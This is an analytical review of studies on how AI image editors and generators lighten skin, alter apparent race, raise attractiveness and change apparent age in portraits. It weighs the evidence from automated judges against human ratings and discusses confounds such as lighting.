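Dermatologists use the six-type Fitzpatrick scale to describe how skin reacts to the sun, from type I, which always burns and never tans, to type VI, which never burns. According to *A survey of skin tone assessment in prospective research*, the original version covered only non-Hispanic White people, and types V and VI came later. Many researchers use it as a scale of skin colour, although it matches measured colour poorly. A photograph doesn't show whether someone burns, so a Fitzpatrick type that software assigns from a photograph is a colour category.

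The Monk Skin Tone scale describes skin colour directly. It has ten shades, from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest), and a person or program picks the shade closest to the skin in a picture. The Harvard sociologist Ellis Monk developed the scale with Google, which released it for anyone to use.

Lighting affects these ratings too. *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling* found that skin photographed in white light was rated 0.70 Monk steps lighter on average than the same skin seen in person. With cross-polarised light, which cuts the shine from the skin's surface, the ratings were 0.15 steps darker than in person. An editor that gives a portrait a bright, glossy studio look could therefore make the skin rate lighter without changing its pigment.

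Perceived race can also affect how people judge a face's skin tone, according to research cited by Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues. If an editor narrows someone's nose and straightens their hair, a rater might see the skin as lighter even if its colour has hardly changed.

### 84 portraits and 20 instructions

*Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* is the main source of evidence on skin lightening in edited photographs. The researchers chose 84 portraits from FairFace, a public collection of face photographs labeled by race, gender and age. They used one portrait for each combination of seven racial groups, two genders and six age groups, so each racial group had 12 portraits.

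The researchers edited each of the 84 portraits with 20 instructions, none of which mentioned race or skin tone. Ten specified an occupation, such as senior executive, surgeon, cleaner or fashion model. The other ten described what the researchers call vulnerabilities, such as using a wheelchair, needing medical care or being at a free food distribution. The researchers ran every instruction on three open-weight editors, which anyone can download: FLUX.2-dev from Black Forest Labs, Step1X-Edit from the Chinese company StepFun, and Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Edit. This produced 5,040 edited portraits.

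Two vision-language models, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, judged each edited image against its source. They scored the change in skin tone from 1 (much darker) to 5 (much lighter), with 3 meaning no change, and the change in race from 1 (same) to 5 (complete change). The researchers counted a race-change score of 3 or more as a change.

The judges saw lighter skin in 62% to 71% of the edited portraits, depending on the editor. The rate was 72% to 75% for Indian and Black people, 54% for East Asian people and 44% for White people. In one example, an edit that portrayed a Black woman in her thirties as a chief executive changed her skin from deep brown to medium tan.

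Changes in apparent race were less common but varied even more by the subject's race, affecting 14% of edits of Indian people and 1% of edits of White people. The table lists the rates for each editor.

| Group in source image | Qwen-Image-Edit | Step1X-Edit | FLUX.2-dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1.7% | 0.0% | 1.3% |
| East Asian | 5.4% | 1.7% | 9.6% |
| Southeast Asian | 15.8% | 3.8% | 15.1% |
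| Latino | 14.2% | 11.7% | 15.1% |
| Black | 6.7% | 15.1% | 16.7% |
| Middle Eastern | 12.1% | 10.0% | 17.9% |
| Indian | 8.8% | 14.2% | 18.5% |

The order of the groups differs between editors, but White people have the lowest rate in every column. Each percentage covers only 240 edits of 12 people, so small differences between the other groups mean little.

The race-change score doesn't show which race a person appears to become, so an Indian man who looks Middle Eastern after the edit could get the same score as one who looks White. Still, if the editors changed people's apparent race at random, White people should have been affected about as often as everyone else. The near-zero rate for White people fits the researchers' view that the edits tend toward White-looking faces. So do examples such as an Indian man whose skin became lighter and nose narrower when an editor turned him into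 a surgeon.

A side experiment on gender is harder to interpret. The researchers tested FLUX.2-dev and Qwen-Image-Edit with 50 sentences about occupations and found that 84% and 86% of the results matched the stereotypical gender for the job. But most of the sentences contained "he" or "she", as in "The lawyer hired the assistant because he needed help with cases." An editor that drew a man may have been following the pronoun rather than a stereotype.

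### How much lightening people could see

The researchers also had three people rate each of 500 of the edited portraits. The human ratings showed a much smaller average change in skin tone than the VLM judges' ratings of the same portraits.

| Editor | VLM judges' skin-tone score | Human raters' skin-tone score |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 3.64 | 3.22 |
| Step1X-Edit | 3.46 | 3.18 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 3.59 | 3.19 |

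Since 3 means no change, people saw only about a third as much lightening. Their scores would average 3.2 if one portrait in five became slightly lighter and the rest stayed the same. The percentages from 44% to 75% all come from the VLM judges, so they probably overstate how often a person would notice lighter skin. The human scores also differed significantly between racial groups, in the same general direction, so the evidence that a gap exists is stronger than the evidence for its size.

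Part of the disagreement may come from how the researchers combined the two judges' scores. They averaged scores that were no more than one point apart and rounded halves up. If one judge chose "no change" (3) and the other "slightly lighter" (4), the result was "slightly lighter", but if one chose "no change" and the other gave a 2, for darkening, the result was "no change". The rule's effect depends on how often the judges split, but it can only push the figures toward lightening. The judges' prompt also included the source person's race, which could have influenced their scores.

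The judges and the human raters gave similar average scores for race change. FLUX.2-dev, for example, received 1.62 from the judges and 1.52 from people. This agreement makes the race-change results more reliable than the lightening percentages. They are also harder to explain by lighting, because brighter light doesn't change facial features such as the width of the nose.

Lighting could still explain some of the lighter skin. A request for a fashion model or a politician may lead an editor to add studio or stage lighting, and nobody measured a neutral surface to correct for it. The study also had no null edits, so we can't tell how much these editors would have lightened skin without a requested change. But the researchers report lightening for both occupations and vulnerabilities, and there is no obvious reason to add flattering light to a food distribution or a hospital.

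Lighting in the source images could also contribute. The researchers rejected photographs with harsh shadows but did not match the lighting between groups. If the portraits of darker-skinned people were dimmer, an editor that gave everyone normal lighting would brighten those portraits more. With 12 people in each group, a few dim photographs could affect the result.

The lightening of White people suggests that something brightens portraits in general, so the 75% rate for one group shouldn't all count as a response to dark skin. It also makes a simple pull toward a medium skin tone less likely, since that would tend to darken the lightest faces. The share of White portraits that became darker would help settle both points, because as many could have become darker as the 44% that became lighter.

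Very light skin also has less room to lighten, and a judge can give a 4 or 5 only if the edited skin is visibly lighter than the source. This limit may explain some of the gap of about 30 percentage points between White people and Black or Indian people. An evaluator could check by comparing people with medium skin to people with dark skin, since both groups have room to become lighter. The lower rate for East Asian people is consistent with this limit but doesn't show how much of the gap the limit explains.

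The researchers caution that they can't identify the cause from the outputs alone, which could be the training photographs, the preference tuning or the way the editors generate images. They also tested only open-weight editors, with one run for each combination of portrait, instruction and editor, so the percentages don't apply to commercial products such as ChatGPT. Nair and colleagues found more overedits for dark-skinned men, which suggests unequal treatment in other editors, but their count of overedits did not include changes in skin tone.

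### Describing the person in the instruction

The researchers then tested whether a more detailed instruction would help. Gemini described seven visible features of the person in each source image: skin tone, face shape, eyes, nose, lips, hair, and distinctive marks or accessories. They put this description before the original instruction. For one Black woman, it began "Maintain the person's deep brown skin with warm undertones". The descriptions omitted race because a racial label might itself trigger a stereotype.

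They reran a sample of 500 of the original edits with the descriptions and reported the results by group for FLUX.2-dev, which had changed people's apparent race the most. The race-change score fell by 1.48 points for Black people, 1.23 for Indian people, 0.56 for East Asian people and 0.06 for White people. The skin-tone score fell by 0.72 points for Black people and 0.03 for White people. This difference makes sense because an instruction to keep someone's skin tone works against lightening when the tone is deep brown but not when it is fair.

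The race-change reductions are too large to describe all of the FLUX.2-dev edits. The average score was originally 1.62 and the lowest possible score is 1, so the average could fall by at most 0.62. But the reductions average 0.87 across seven groups of nearly equal size. They may come from a subset of edits that had changed the person most. The skin-tone reductions, which don't have this problem, average 0.46, or about two-thirds of the lightening the judges originally saw in this editor's outputs. Human raters also saw less change in the people when the instruction included a description.

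The descriptions made the requested edits less successful. The score for edit success, which also runs from 1 to 5, fell by 0.43 points on average. Some of the reduction in race change could therefore come from weaker edits, since an editor that changes a photograph less is less likely to alter the person. Step1X-Edit, which failed to carry out or barely carried out 22% of the original instructions, also had the lowest overall rate of race change. To separate the effect of the descriptions from that of weaker edits, the researchers could compare only edits that were equally successful with and without a description.

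*Evaluating Demographic Misrepresentation in Image-to-Image Portrait Editing* (Seo, Hong and colleagues, 2026), an earlier account of the same study, concluded that the uneven benefit reveals a "default to White" in the editors. The latest version more cautiously calls this a pattern in the outputs. It also points out that relying on descriptions means the people whose faces the editors alter most often have to do the most work. A White user can usually type "make me a surgeon" and still look White, while an Indian user may first have to describe their own skin and nose. The researchers argue that editors should preserve these features by default.

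### Neutral prompts without a source image

Text-to-image audits find a strong lean toward White faces, but they can't show whether a model lightens a real person's skin, because the pictures are made from words alone. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) tested two commercial generators, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (the original Nano Banana) and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. Each generator made 400 photorealistic pictures for each of four prompts: "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone". Face-analysis software then classified the 3,200 pictures.

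The software labelled 96.4% of the people as White (95.9% for Google's model and 96.9% for OpenAI's). In the remaining 115 pictures, it labelled 48 people as Latino, 38 as Black, 23 as Middle Eastern and 6 as Asian. It labelled nobody in the pictures from Google's model as Black or Asian. White people are a minority of the world's population, so the skew towards them is very large by that standard. But the exact percentage depends on how the software classifies invented faces, and it may have labelled some people White whom human viewers would see as Latino or Middle Eastern.

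The two generators differed more in skin tone than in apparent race. Average Monk ratings ranged from 3.4 to 3.9 for OpenAI's model and from 4.2 to 5.1 for Google's, depending on the prompt, with Google's highest average for "a person". Only 65 of Google's 1,600 pictures fell outside the White category. The software must therefore have labelled at least 335 of the 400 people for "a person" as White, even though their average skin tone was in the middle of the Monk scale. An audit that measured only skin tone would have missed much of the lean toward White faces.

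Balestri tried to correct for lighting by treating the brightest part of the background as white and adjusting the rest of the picture to match. Before this correction, warm light made skin measure darker, which hid some of the lean toward light skin. Lighting can therefore skew an audit in either direction. The correction can't remove the effect of make-up. Google's model drew women in 94% of its pictures, often with blush or warm contouring on the cheeks, which may partly explain its darker average skin tone.

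### High-income and low-income families

Comparing two prompts avoids having to choose an outside standard. In *Colorism in Multimodal AI*, Maurya, Shukla and Panat (2026) asked three commercial generators for an ID photo of someone with a given occupation "from a high income family" or "from a low income family". They used 210 occupations and two versions of each prompt, one also specifying a plain background, a neutral expression and no make-up. After removing failed pictures, they had 2,515 portraits.

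GPT-5 mini rated the skin tones on the Monk scale. The table shows the average ratings, where a higher number means darker skin.

| Generator | High income | Low income | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 2.88 | 4.42 | 1.54 |
| GPT-5 Image Mini | 3.52 | 5.13 | 1.61 |
| Grok 2 Image | 4.26 | 5.06 | 0.79 |

Across the three generators, 96.4% of the people from high-income families were rated in the lighter half of the scale, compared with 69.4% of those from low-income families. The stricter prompts reduced the difference slightly, to between 0.64 and 1.52 steps, but chance could explain the reduction. Since those prompts ruled out make-up and elaborate backgrounds, neither is likely to be the main cause of the difference.

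On a set of real photographs with known Monk ratings, the rating software, GPT-5 mini, was wrong by 0.93 steps on average, while 60 volunteers were wrong by 1.46. Random errors of this size would largely cancel out over hundreds of portraits. A consistent error would matter more, for example if the software rated the same skin as darker when the person wore shabby clothes. Maurya and colleagues did not test the software's accuracy on generated pictures, so they can't rule out such an error.

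They also replaced some job titles with local ones, such as "boda boda driver", an East African motorcycle taxi driver. This could make the portraits darker overall, but the same title appeared in both the high-income and low-income prompts, so it doesn't explain the difference between them.

Maurya and colleagues conclude that the generators "encode and amplify" stereotypes about race and wealth. The results support the claim that they encode them, because changing only the word for income changed the skin tone. To show amplification, the researchers would need to know how skin tone varies with income among real people or in the training pictures. In many countries, people with darker skin tend to earn less, and the generators may be exaggerating this pattern or only copying it.

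An editor built from such a generator could carry the association between wealth and light skin into real photographs. If so, asking it to turn someone into a senior executive should lighten their skin more than asking it to turn the same person into a cleaner. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* used both instructions on the same 84 people, so its data would allow this comparison. But the association can't fully explain the lightening in that study, because the editors also lightened people's skin when the instructions described poverty or illness.

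## Greater attractiveness

Software can estimate skin colour from pixels, though lighting makes the estimate unreliable, but attractiveness is not a physical quantity. An attractiveness score comes from people who rate faces or from a program that predicts their ratings, so a high score means only that a face suits the taste of a particular group of raters. Researchers have mainly scored faces generated from text, which people consistently rate as more attractive than photographed faces. Almost no scores exist for the same face before and after an edit.

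### Who rated the faces

Two collections of rated photographs supply most of the scores in this section. *SCUT-FBP5500* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2018) contains 5,500 front-facing photographs of people aged 15 to 60. Of the faces, 4,000 are Asian and 1,500 are Caucasian, with equal numbers of men and women. Sixty volunteers in China, aged 18 to 27, rated every face from 1 to 5, and each face's score is its average rating. The ratings of a single face usually had a standard deviation of 0.6 to 0.7 points, so a face with a score of 3 got some 2s and 4s.

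Lebedeva, Guo and Ying's *MEBeauty* (2022) covers about 2,500 faces from six ethnic groups, rated from 1 to 10. Its current release contains 68,868 ratings from 593 people, or about 28 per face. Each face had a different set of raters, so Lebedeva corrects for people who tend to give high or low ratings, which changes some scores by up to 1.2 points. The age, gender and ethnicity of most raters are missing, so it is hard to say whose taste the scores represent. Lebedeva warns in the documentation that a model trained on the data "learns only the preferences of these raters".

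A third source is CelebA, the celebrity collection that Nair and colleagues used to count overedits. It labels each of its 202,599 photographs as "attractive" or not. In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) point out that CelebA's creators say only that a professional labeling company assigned the labels. When Wu and colleagues had two people independently label 1,000 of the photographs, they disagreed about attractiveness on 377, compared with 3 for eyeglasses. Random labels would have produced about 500 disagreements. The collection also contains 5,068 pairs of copies of the same face picture, and in 482 of these pairs only one copy is labeled "attractive".

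*Cross-cultural perception of female facial appearance* (2020) notes that earlier research found high agreement, both within and between cultures, about which faces are attractive. But those studies used faces from a narrow age range and often compared cultures in one direction only, so they did not settle whether the standards are universal.

### How well the scoring programs agree

Hamel and Busch (2025), in *Analysis of Bias in Deep Learning Facial Beauty Regressors*, trained two neural networks of the same design, one on SCUT-FBP5500 and one on MEBeauty, then tested each on the other's photographs. With scores rescaled to 0–1, the SCUT-trained network's typical error rose from 0.09 to 0.15, and the MEBeauty-trained network's rose from 0.11 to 0.17.

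The two programs also ranked ethnic groups differently on FairFace, the public collection that supplied the portraits for *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*. On average, the SCUT-trained program scored Middle Eastern faces highest and Southeast Asian faces lowest, while the MEBeauty-trained program scored East Asian faces highest and Black faces lowest. The group averages differed by less than 0.05, and with about 85,000 photographs even trivial differences are statistically significant. But if an editor changed someone's apparent race, one program's attractiveness score could rise while the other's fell.

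*Beauty is in the AI of the beholder* (2026) compared VLMs with 2,513 human raters on 102 standardised portraits and found that the VLMs systematically overrate attractiveness. If this error is constant, it cancels out when an evaluator compares a VLM judge's scores for a source image and its edit, but not when the evaluator compares the judge's scores with people's.

### 51,300 faces from 27 generators

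The largest study of attractiveness in AI images, *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues, October 2026), tested 27 text-to-image generators released between 2022 and 2026. Each prompt described a person by group, sex and job, such as a Nigerian female lawyer, and asked for a full face looking at the camera, but did not mention the person's looks.

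The researchers combined 14 racial, ethnic and national terms with two sexes and eight jobs, and requested five images of each combination, or 1,120 per generator. Prompts that left out the group, sex or job brought the total to 51,300 images. Three programs then scored the faces and 89,435 photographs of real people. One had learned from SCUT-FBP5500, one from MEBeauty and one from CelebA's "attractive" label. The researchers expressed each gap as Cohen's d:

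d = (average score of generated faces − average score of photographs) / standard deviation

Averaged over the 27 generators, d was 1.23 for the SCUT-trained program, 0.94 for the MEBeauty-trained program and 0.43 for the CelebA-trained one. If the photographs' scores follow a bell curve, a d of 1.23 places the average generated face above about 89% of the photographs. Under both the SCUT-trained and MEBeauty-trained programs, 24 of the 27 generators scored significantly above the photographs.

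Alvero and colleagues also asked 550 US adults to rate the attractiveness of 760 of the generated faces and 614 photographed faces on a scale of 1 to 7. The raters saw only an oval crop of each face, without hair, clothes or background. The photographs averaged 3.10. All 23 generators with at least ten rated images averaged higher, by 0.34 to 2.06 points. The gap appeared for male and female faces and within each of six broad racial and ethnic groups. Sexual attraction alone does not explain the gap, because women attracted to men rated generated women 1.37 points above photographed women.

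The generated faces' attractiveness scores varied more than the photographs' did, with 1.5 times the variance under the SCUT-trained program and 2.8 times under the MEBeauty-trained one. Some of that spread comes from pooling 27 different generators.

### Which photographs to compare with

The size of the gap depends on which photographs the researchers choose. FairFace, a collection of Flickr photographs, made up nearly four-fifths of the comparison set. The study's supplement repeats the calculation for each collection separately.

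| Photographs | SCUT-trained | MEBeauty-trained | CelebA-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago Face Database | 1.98 | 1.08 | 0.39 |
| IdenProf | 1.82 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| London Set | 1.52 | 0.70 | −0.22 |
| FairFace | 1.37 | 1.13 | 1.26 |
| SCUT-FBP5500 | 0.48 | 0.18 | −0.98 |
| MEBeauty | 0.06 | 0.02 | −0.78 |

The first two programs score the generated faces barely higher than MEBeauty's photographs, and the third scores them clearly lower. A program scoring its own training photographs can't fully explain this, because the SCUT-trained program gives nearly the same result as the MEBeauty-trained one. More likely, the people in MEBeauty are better-looking than average or their photographs are more flattering. The London Set's photographs show neutral expressions under uniform lighting, which is unflattering to most people.

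The automated results therefore support a narrower claim than the headline figure suggests. Generated faces score well above those in everyday snapshots and laboratory portraits, but about level with those in MEBeauty, a collection of pictures from the web. The human ratings used a single pool of photographs, so they don't show whether people would also see little difference between generated faces and MEBeauty's.

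Alvero and colleagues also compared the generated faces with a much higher standard, 14,917 profile photographs of professional fashion models. The fashion models scored higher than the generated faces, by 0.85 standard deviations on the SCUT-trained program and 0.60 on the MEBeauty-trained one. Still, 23% of the generated faces scored above the median fashion model, and faces from one generator, Playground 2.5, had a higher average score than the fashion models on both programs. Among faces from prompts for women, 37% scored above the median fashion model. That share may be higher partly because the MEBeauty-trained program scored generated women almost one standard deviation above generated men, although the SCUT-trained program scored them slightly below. No human raters took part in this comparison.

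### Differences between racial groups

The SCUT-trained program rated faces from prompts for White people most attractive, while the MEBeauty-trained program rated faces from prompts for Korean people most attractive. All three programs ranked Ethiopian, Black and Nigerian faces in the bottom three, with Nigerian faces last. The first two programs scored White faces above Black faces for every generator.

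Faces labeled Nigerian also scored below those labeled Black, Mexican below Hispanic or Latino, and Indian below South Asian. The gap between White and Black faces was about the same for high-prestige jobs, such as doctor, as for lower-prestige ones, such as cook.

These programs might give higher scores to White faces in any picture, whether AI-generated or real. To check, Alvero and colleagues measured the White–Black gap in scores for photographs of real people. The table gives the gaps on each program's own scale, so they can be compared between columns but not between rows.

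| Program | Gap in photographs | Gap in generated faces |
|---|---|---|
| SCUT-trained | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| MEBeauty-trained | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| CelebA-trained | 0.03 | 0.17 |

The gap is larger in generated faces under every program. The researchers then calculated how much more generation raised the scores of White faces:

(White generated − White photographs) − (Black generated − Black photographs)

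If a program adds a fixed bonus to every White face, the bonus cancels out in the first bracket. The remaining difference was 0.73 standard deviations for the SCUT-trained program, 0.69 for the MEBeauty-trained one and about 0.45 for the CelebA-trained one. As Alvero and colleagues acknowledge, the subtraction can't remove every bias. If a program adds more points for smooth skin on a light face than on a dark one, equally smooth White and Black faces will show unequal gains.

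Skin lightness explains little of the White–Black gap. After the researchers adjusted for it, along with apparent age, facial fatness and blur, 94% of the gap remained under the SCUT-trained program. Adding 38 other features, such as hair, make-up and beards, left 77% under that program and 99% under the MEBeauty-trained one. The gap disappeared under the CelebA-trained program, but the 38 features came from the same software as that program's attractiveness score, so the adjustment may have removed the difference it was supposed to explain.

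The adjustment suggests that an audit of skin tone would miss most of this difference. An editor could leave someone's skin colour unchanged and still bring the rest of the face closer to what these programs score highly. However, the listed features can't capture everything about a face, and the adjustment doesn't identify a cause.

### Programs and people disagree about newer models

The programs' scores show the gap between generated faces and photographs shrinking in newer releases and disappearing for three commercial generators. The human ratings show no general decline in the gap. The table gives both results, with d averaged across the three programs.

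| Generator | Gap according to programs (d) | Gap according to people (points out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Midjourney v6 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Midjourney v7 | 0.77 | 1.57 |
| Midjourney v8 | 0.36 | 1.62 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 1.15 | 2.06 |
| GPT Image 2 | 0.65 | 1.81 |
| Nano Banana 2 | −0.01 | 0.62 |
| Grok Image | −0.22 | 0.59 |
| Nano Banana Pro | −0.52 | 0.37 |

Midjourney's gap fell by more than half according to the programs but rose by two-thirds according to people. The gap for OpenAI's generators fell slightly in the human ratings, but each figure rests on about 30 images, so the decline is within the margin of error. The programs can also overstate a gap. PixArt-Sigma, an open-weight model from 2024, has an average d of 1.50, yet people rated its faces only 0.50 points above the photographs.

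An average over three programs can also hide a large disagreement among them. The SCUT-trained program scored Nano Banana Pro's faces slightly above the photographs (0.15), while the MEBeauty-trained one scored them far below (−1.41).

People's ratings deserve more weight here, because the programs are meant to predict them and do so only moderately well. Across individual images, the correlation with the 550 raters' scores was 0.61 for the MEBeauty-trained program, 0.51 for the CelebA-trained one and 0.48 for the SCUT-trained one. The researchers had chosen the SCUT-trained program as their main measure and set a minimum correlation of 0.50 in advance, so it narrowly missed their threshold. The programs agreed no better with each other, with correlations of 0.41 to 0.51.

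Alvero and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that programs trained on photographs may miss whatever makes newer synthetic faces appealing. Whatever the reason, a developer who checked a new model only with scoring software could conclude that the problem was gone even though people still saw it.

The human ratings also have limits. All the raters lived in the United States, and they could generally tell generated faces from photographs when asked afterwards. Some raters may have given generated pictures higher ratings for their polish rather than for the faces in them.

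### A generator and its own training photographs

Developers of current generators rarely release their training photographs, so outsiders can seldom check whether a generator produces faces more attractive than those it was trained on. StyleGAN2, a face generator from 2020, allows this check because it was trained on a public collection, FFHQ. Alvero and colleagues scored 211 StyleGAN2 faces and 45,676 FFHQ photographs for attractiveness. The generated faces scored higher, with a d of 0.45 under the SCUT-trained program and 0.39 under the MEBeauty-trained one.

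With 211 faces, the margin of error is about ±0.14, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. StyleGAN2 takes no text prompts and had no preference tuning, so neither caused it. One possible cause is that people find averaged faces attractive.

Current generators scored even higher than StyleGAN2, by 0.86 under the SCUT-trained program and by 0.52 under the MEBeauty-trained one. Different training photographs could explain this, and so could reward models that favour attractive faces, the subject of *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026). But the CelebA-trained program scored StyleGAN2's faces 0.46 above those of current generators. The comparison is therefore modest evidence that a generator can exceed its training photographs in attractiveness, and it can't show how much of today's gap arises that way.

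### Attractiveness and favourable traits

People tend to judge attractive faces as more competent and trustworthy, which psychologists call the attractiveness halo effect. *When Algorithms Play Favorites* (Doh, Gulati et al., 2025) found that Stable Diffusion 2.1 similarly linked attractiveness with positive traits in the faces it generated. Three gender classification programs also made more mistakes on faces generated from prompts with negative traits than on faces from prompts with positive ones, and Asian and Black women were affected most.

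The same group extended the work to a newer generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, in *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026). They generated images by explicitly prompting for attractive or unattractive people of different races and genders. Alvero and colleagues tested their three scoring programs on 26,382 of these images, and all three separated the attractive group from the unattractive one by a wide margin. The programs can therefore detect large differences in synthetic faces, even if they rank the newest generators poorly.

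If an image editor has learned the same association between attractiveness and traits such as trustworthiness, a request about character could change someone's features. "Make me look more trustworthy" might produce clearer skin and a narrower jaw, although a relaxed expression would satisfy the request. The association does not obviously explain why a face would change when the instruction is to add a hat.

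### A hiring experiment

Alvero and colleagues also tested whether seeing very attractive generated faces affects how people judge real ones. In a preregistered study, they recruited 570 US adults to assess applicants for a customer service job. Each participant first rated four applicants, to show how strict they were, and then 20 more. Twelve of the 20 had real photographs that were the same for every participant. The other eight had unmodified real faces, retouched versions of those faces, or AI-generated faces, depending on the participant's group. The written qualifications were the same across groups.

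The table shows how each group judged the twelve applicants that everyone saw.

| Faces on the other eight profiles | Hireability (1–7) | Sent to interview | Trustworthiness (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 5.26 | 77.4% | 5.22 |
| Retouched | 5.26 | 78.2% | 5.23 |
| AI-generated | 5.07 | 72.5% | 5.00 |

After adjustment for each participant's strictness, the AI-generated faces lowered hireability by 0.15 points and trustworthiness by 0.17. The odds of an interview fell by 23%, which here means about one fewer interview for every 20 applicants. All three effects were statistically significant, though only narrowly for hireability (P = 0.042) and interviews (P = 0.037).

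Applicants with AI-generated faces were rated slightly higher than applicants with real faces, by 0.16 points for hireability and 0.13 points for trustworthiness, but their interview rate was not significantly higher. A general dislike of AI-looking profiles is therefore a less likely reason for the other applicants' lower ratings.

Retouching had no effect, but the retouching was mild. The researchers smoothed and brightened the faces just enough to match a one-tap setting in the photo app Facetune, which raises the SCUT-trained score by 0.127 on a five-point scale. The AI-generated faces had a small effect, but they were far more attractive than the real ones, with an average rating of 5.75 out of 7 from the earlier raters, compared with 2.99. The result therefore doesn't show that retouched photographs are harmless or that AI-generated ones do damage because they are AI-generated.

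The researchers chose the eight AI-generated faces for their high ratings, so ordinary output might have a weaker effect. The sets also differed in other ways; for example, the real set included two White and two East Asian faces, while the AI-generated set included two Indian and two Brazilian ones. In the earlier rating study, people identified the eight generated faces as AI in 79% of judgments.

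There is also little evidence that participants were simply contrasting each applicant with the previous face. If they were, applicants should have done worst immediately after an AI-generated profile, and the researchers found no sign of this. The effect did not clearly grow as participants saw more generated faces. The experiment covered one job in one session, and nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

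### Attractiveness before and after an edit

Alvero and colleagues' results all concern generation, so they don't show that editors make anyone more attractive. They are still a reason to test editors, because companies often use the same model for both tasks. FLUX.2 had one of the two largest White–Black gaps in the audit under the SCUT-trained program and the largest under the MEBeauty-trained one. Its editing version also changed people's apparent race most often in *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*. This overlap is only suggestive, since it involves one model family.

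A direct test would have people rate the same faces before and after a narrow edit, with a null edit as the control. No research paper up to late 2026 appears to report such a test for editors that follow written instructions. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* has suitable image pairs, but its main findings concern skin tone and apparent race. Ilyosbekov's finding of "generic beautification" in commercial editors comes closer, but it rests on a few invented people and on requests for cosmetic surgery, which are partly meant to change attractiveness.

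Gulati, Martínez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *What is beautiful is still good*, had people rate the attractiveness of the same individuals with and without a beauty filter. The filter raised the median rating by 1 point out of 7, and no face lost attractiveness. Faces with higher initial ratings gained less, though they also had less room to improve. If the filter had pulled faces toward the average, it should have made the most attractive people less attractive, which did not happen.

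Beauty filters are meant to increase attractiveness, so these gains don't measure unrequested change, but they are a useful comparison for it. An editor that raised attractiveness ratings by a full point while adding a hat would have as large an effect as a filter chosen deliberately.

### Recognising an enhanced version of oneself

People may be unreliable judges of whether an edited picture still looks like them, because they may accept a flattering version of their face as accurate. Nicholas Epley and Erin Whitchurch tested this in 2008, in experiments described in Scientific American's *Think You're Good-Looking?*. They photographed students with neutral expressions and, two to four weeks later, asked them to find their real face among 11 images. The other images blended the student's face, to varying degrees, with a very attractive composite face or with the faces of people who had a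 craniofacial syndrome.

The students were more likely to pick a more attractive version as their own. This tendency was related to measures of their self-worth (Cazzato, Ellis and Makris, 2024, *‘Magic cosmetic fillers’*).

Later work with different methods supports the finding. In *Beyond attractiveness*, Keller and Walker (2019) changed how attractive and likeable participants' faces looked, then asked the participants to recognise themselves. In a second study, they covered each participant's face with random patterns of visual noise and asked in which version the participant recognised themselves more. Averaging the chosen patterns showed how each person's self-image differed from their face. Both studies found a bias toward a more attractive self-image.

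Cazzato and colleagues found more mixed results. They blended the faces of 30 young women with those of strangers who had had lip or cheek fillers, and asked whether each blend showed the participant or the stranger. The women leaned toward seeing themselves when they had half a second to look, but toward seeing the stranger when they had two seconds. This is only a loose test of the original finding, because the blends added a stranger's features along with the enhancement, but it raises the possibility that users who glance at an edit will accept changes they would notice if they looked longer.

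Other evidence suggests that people know their faces fairly well. *The Self in the Mind's Eye* used random variations to reconstruct how 116 adults pictured themselves, and the resulting portraits resembled their real faces. People with higher social self-esteem produced more accurate portraits, which is some evidence against the idea that confidence leads people to flatter themselves.

The bias is probably real but limited. It would matter most for small improvements, such as smoother skin or slightly larger eyes, and less for a change as large as the blue eyes in Rona Wang's headshot. Epley and Whitchurch's students also had to rely on memory, while someone who has just edited a photograph can look at the original. An evaluator who asks users whether an edit looks like them should also ask people who know them.

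## Younger faces and erased visible differences

Smoother skin can raise an attractiveness score and make a face look younger. An editor that smooths away wrinkles might also remove a scar or a birthmark. Text-to-image generators often produce young faces, but researchers have barely measured whether editors make real people look younger. There is even less evidence on scars and skin conditions, and most of it comes from news reports.

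### How software estimates age

To measure apparent age, an evaluator can ask people to guess how old someone looks or use software trained on photographs labelled with people's ages. Developers usually report the software's mean absolute error:

mean absolute error = (1/n) Σ |estimated age − real age|

NIST, the US standards agency, runs an ongoing test of these programs. In 2014 the best one had an average error of 4.3 years and came within five years of the real age for 67% of people. By 2024 the leading program's error was about 2.75 years on application and border photographs, according to Biometric Update's *Age estimation leaders emerge in NIST evaluation*.

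Part of this error arises because some people look older or younger than they are. If a 60-year-old looks 50, a program that guesses 50 is off by ten years but has described the face correctly. Like other errors that recur in both pictures, this one mostly cancels out when the two estimates are compared.

An audit has to average over many people because random errors in age estimates don't cancel in a single pair of pictures. If errors follow a bell curve, a mean absolute error of 2.75 years corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.4 years. If the errors in the two pictures were also independent, the difference between the estimates would have a standard deviation of about 4.9 years. One person's estimated age would then have to change by nearly ten years before chance became an unlikely explanation.

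The size of the face can also affect age estimates. NIST now reports errors by the number of pixels between the pupils, according to Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance*. AI editors often return a picture at a different resolution from the original, so an evaluator should resize both faces to match before estimating their ages.

The choice of age estimator also affects the result. *TimeMachine* (2025), a method for deliberately making faces older or younger, used five estimators to compare its results with those of earlier methods. Both the size of the errors and the ranking of the earlier methods varied between estimators. An audit should therefore use at least two.

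### Why smoothing lowers the estimate

Age shows in the hair, in the texture of the skin (wrinkles and age spots) and in the shape of the face (a sagging jaw or drooping eyelids). Smoothing removes wrinkles without changing the jaw, but software that has learned to associate wrinkles with age will still estimate a lower age. *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations* (2026) shows that surface changes alone, such as make-up, can shift an age estimate.

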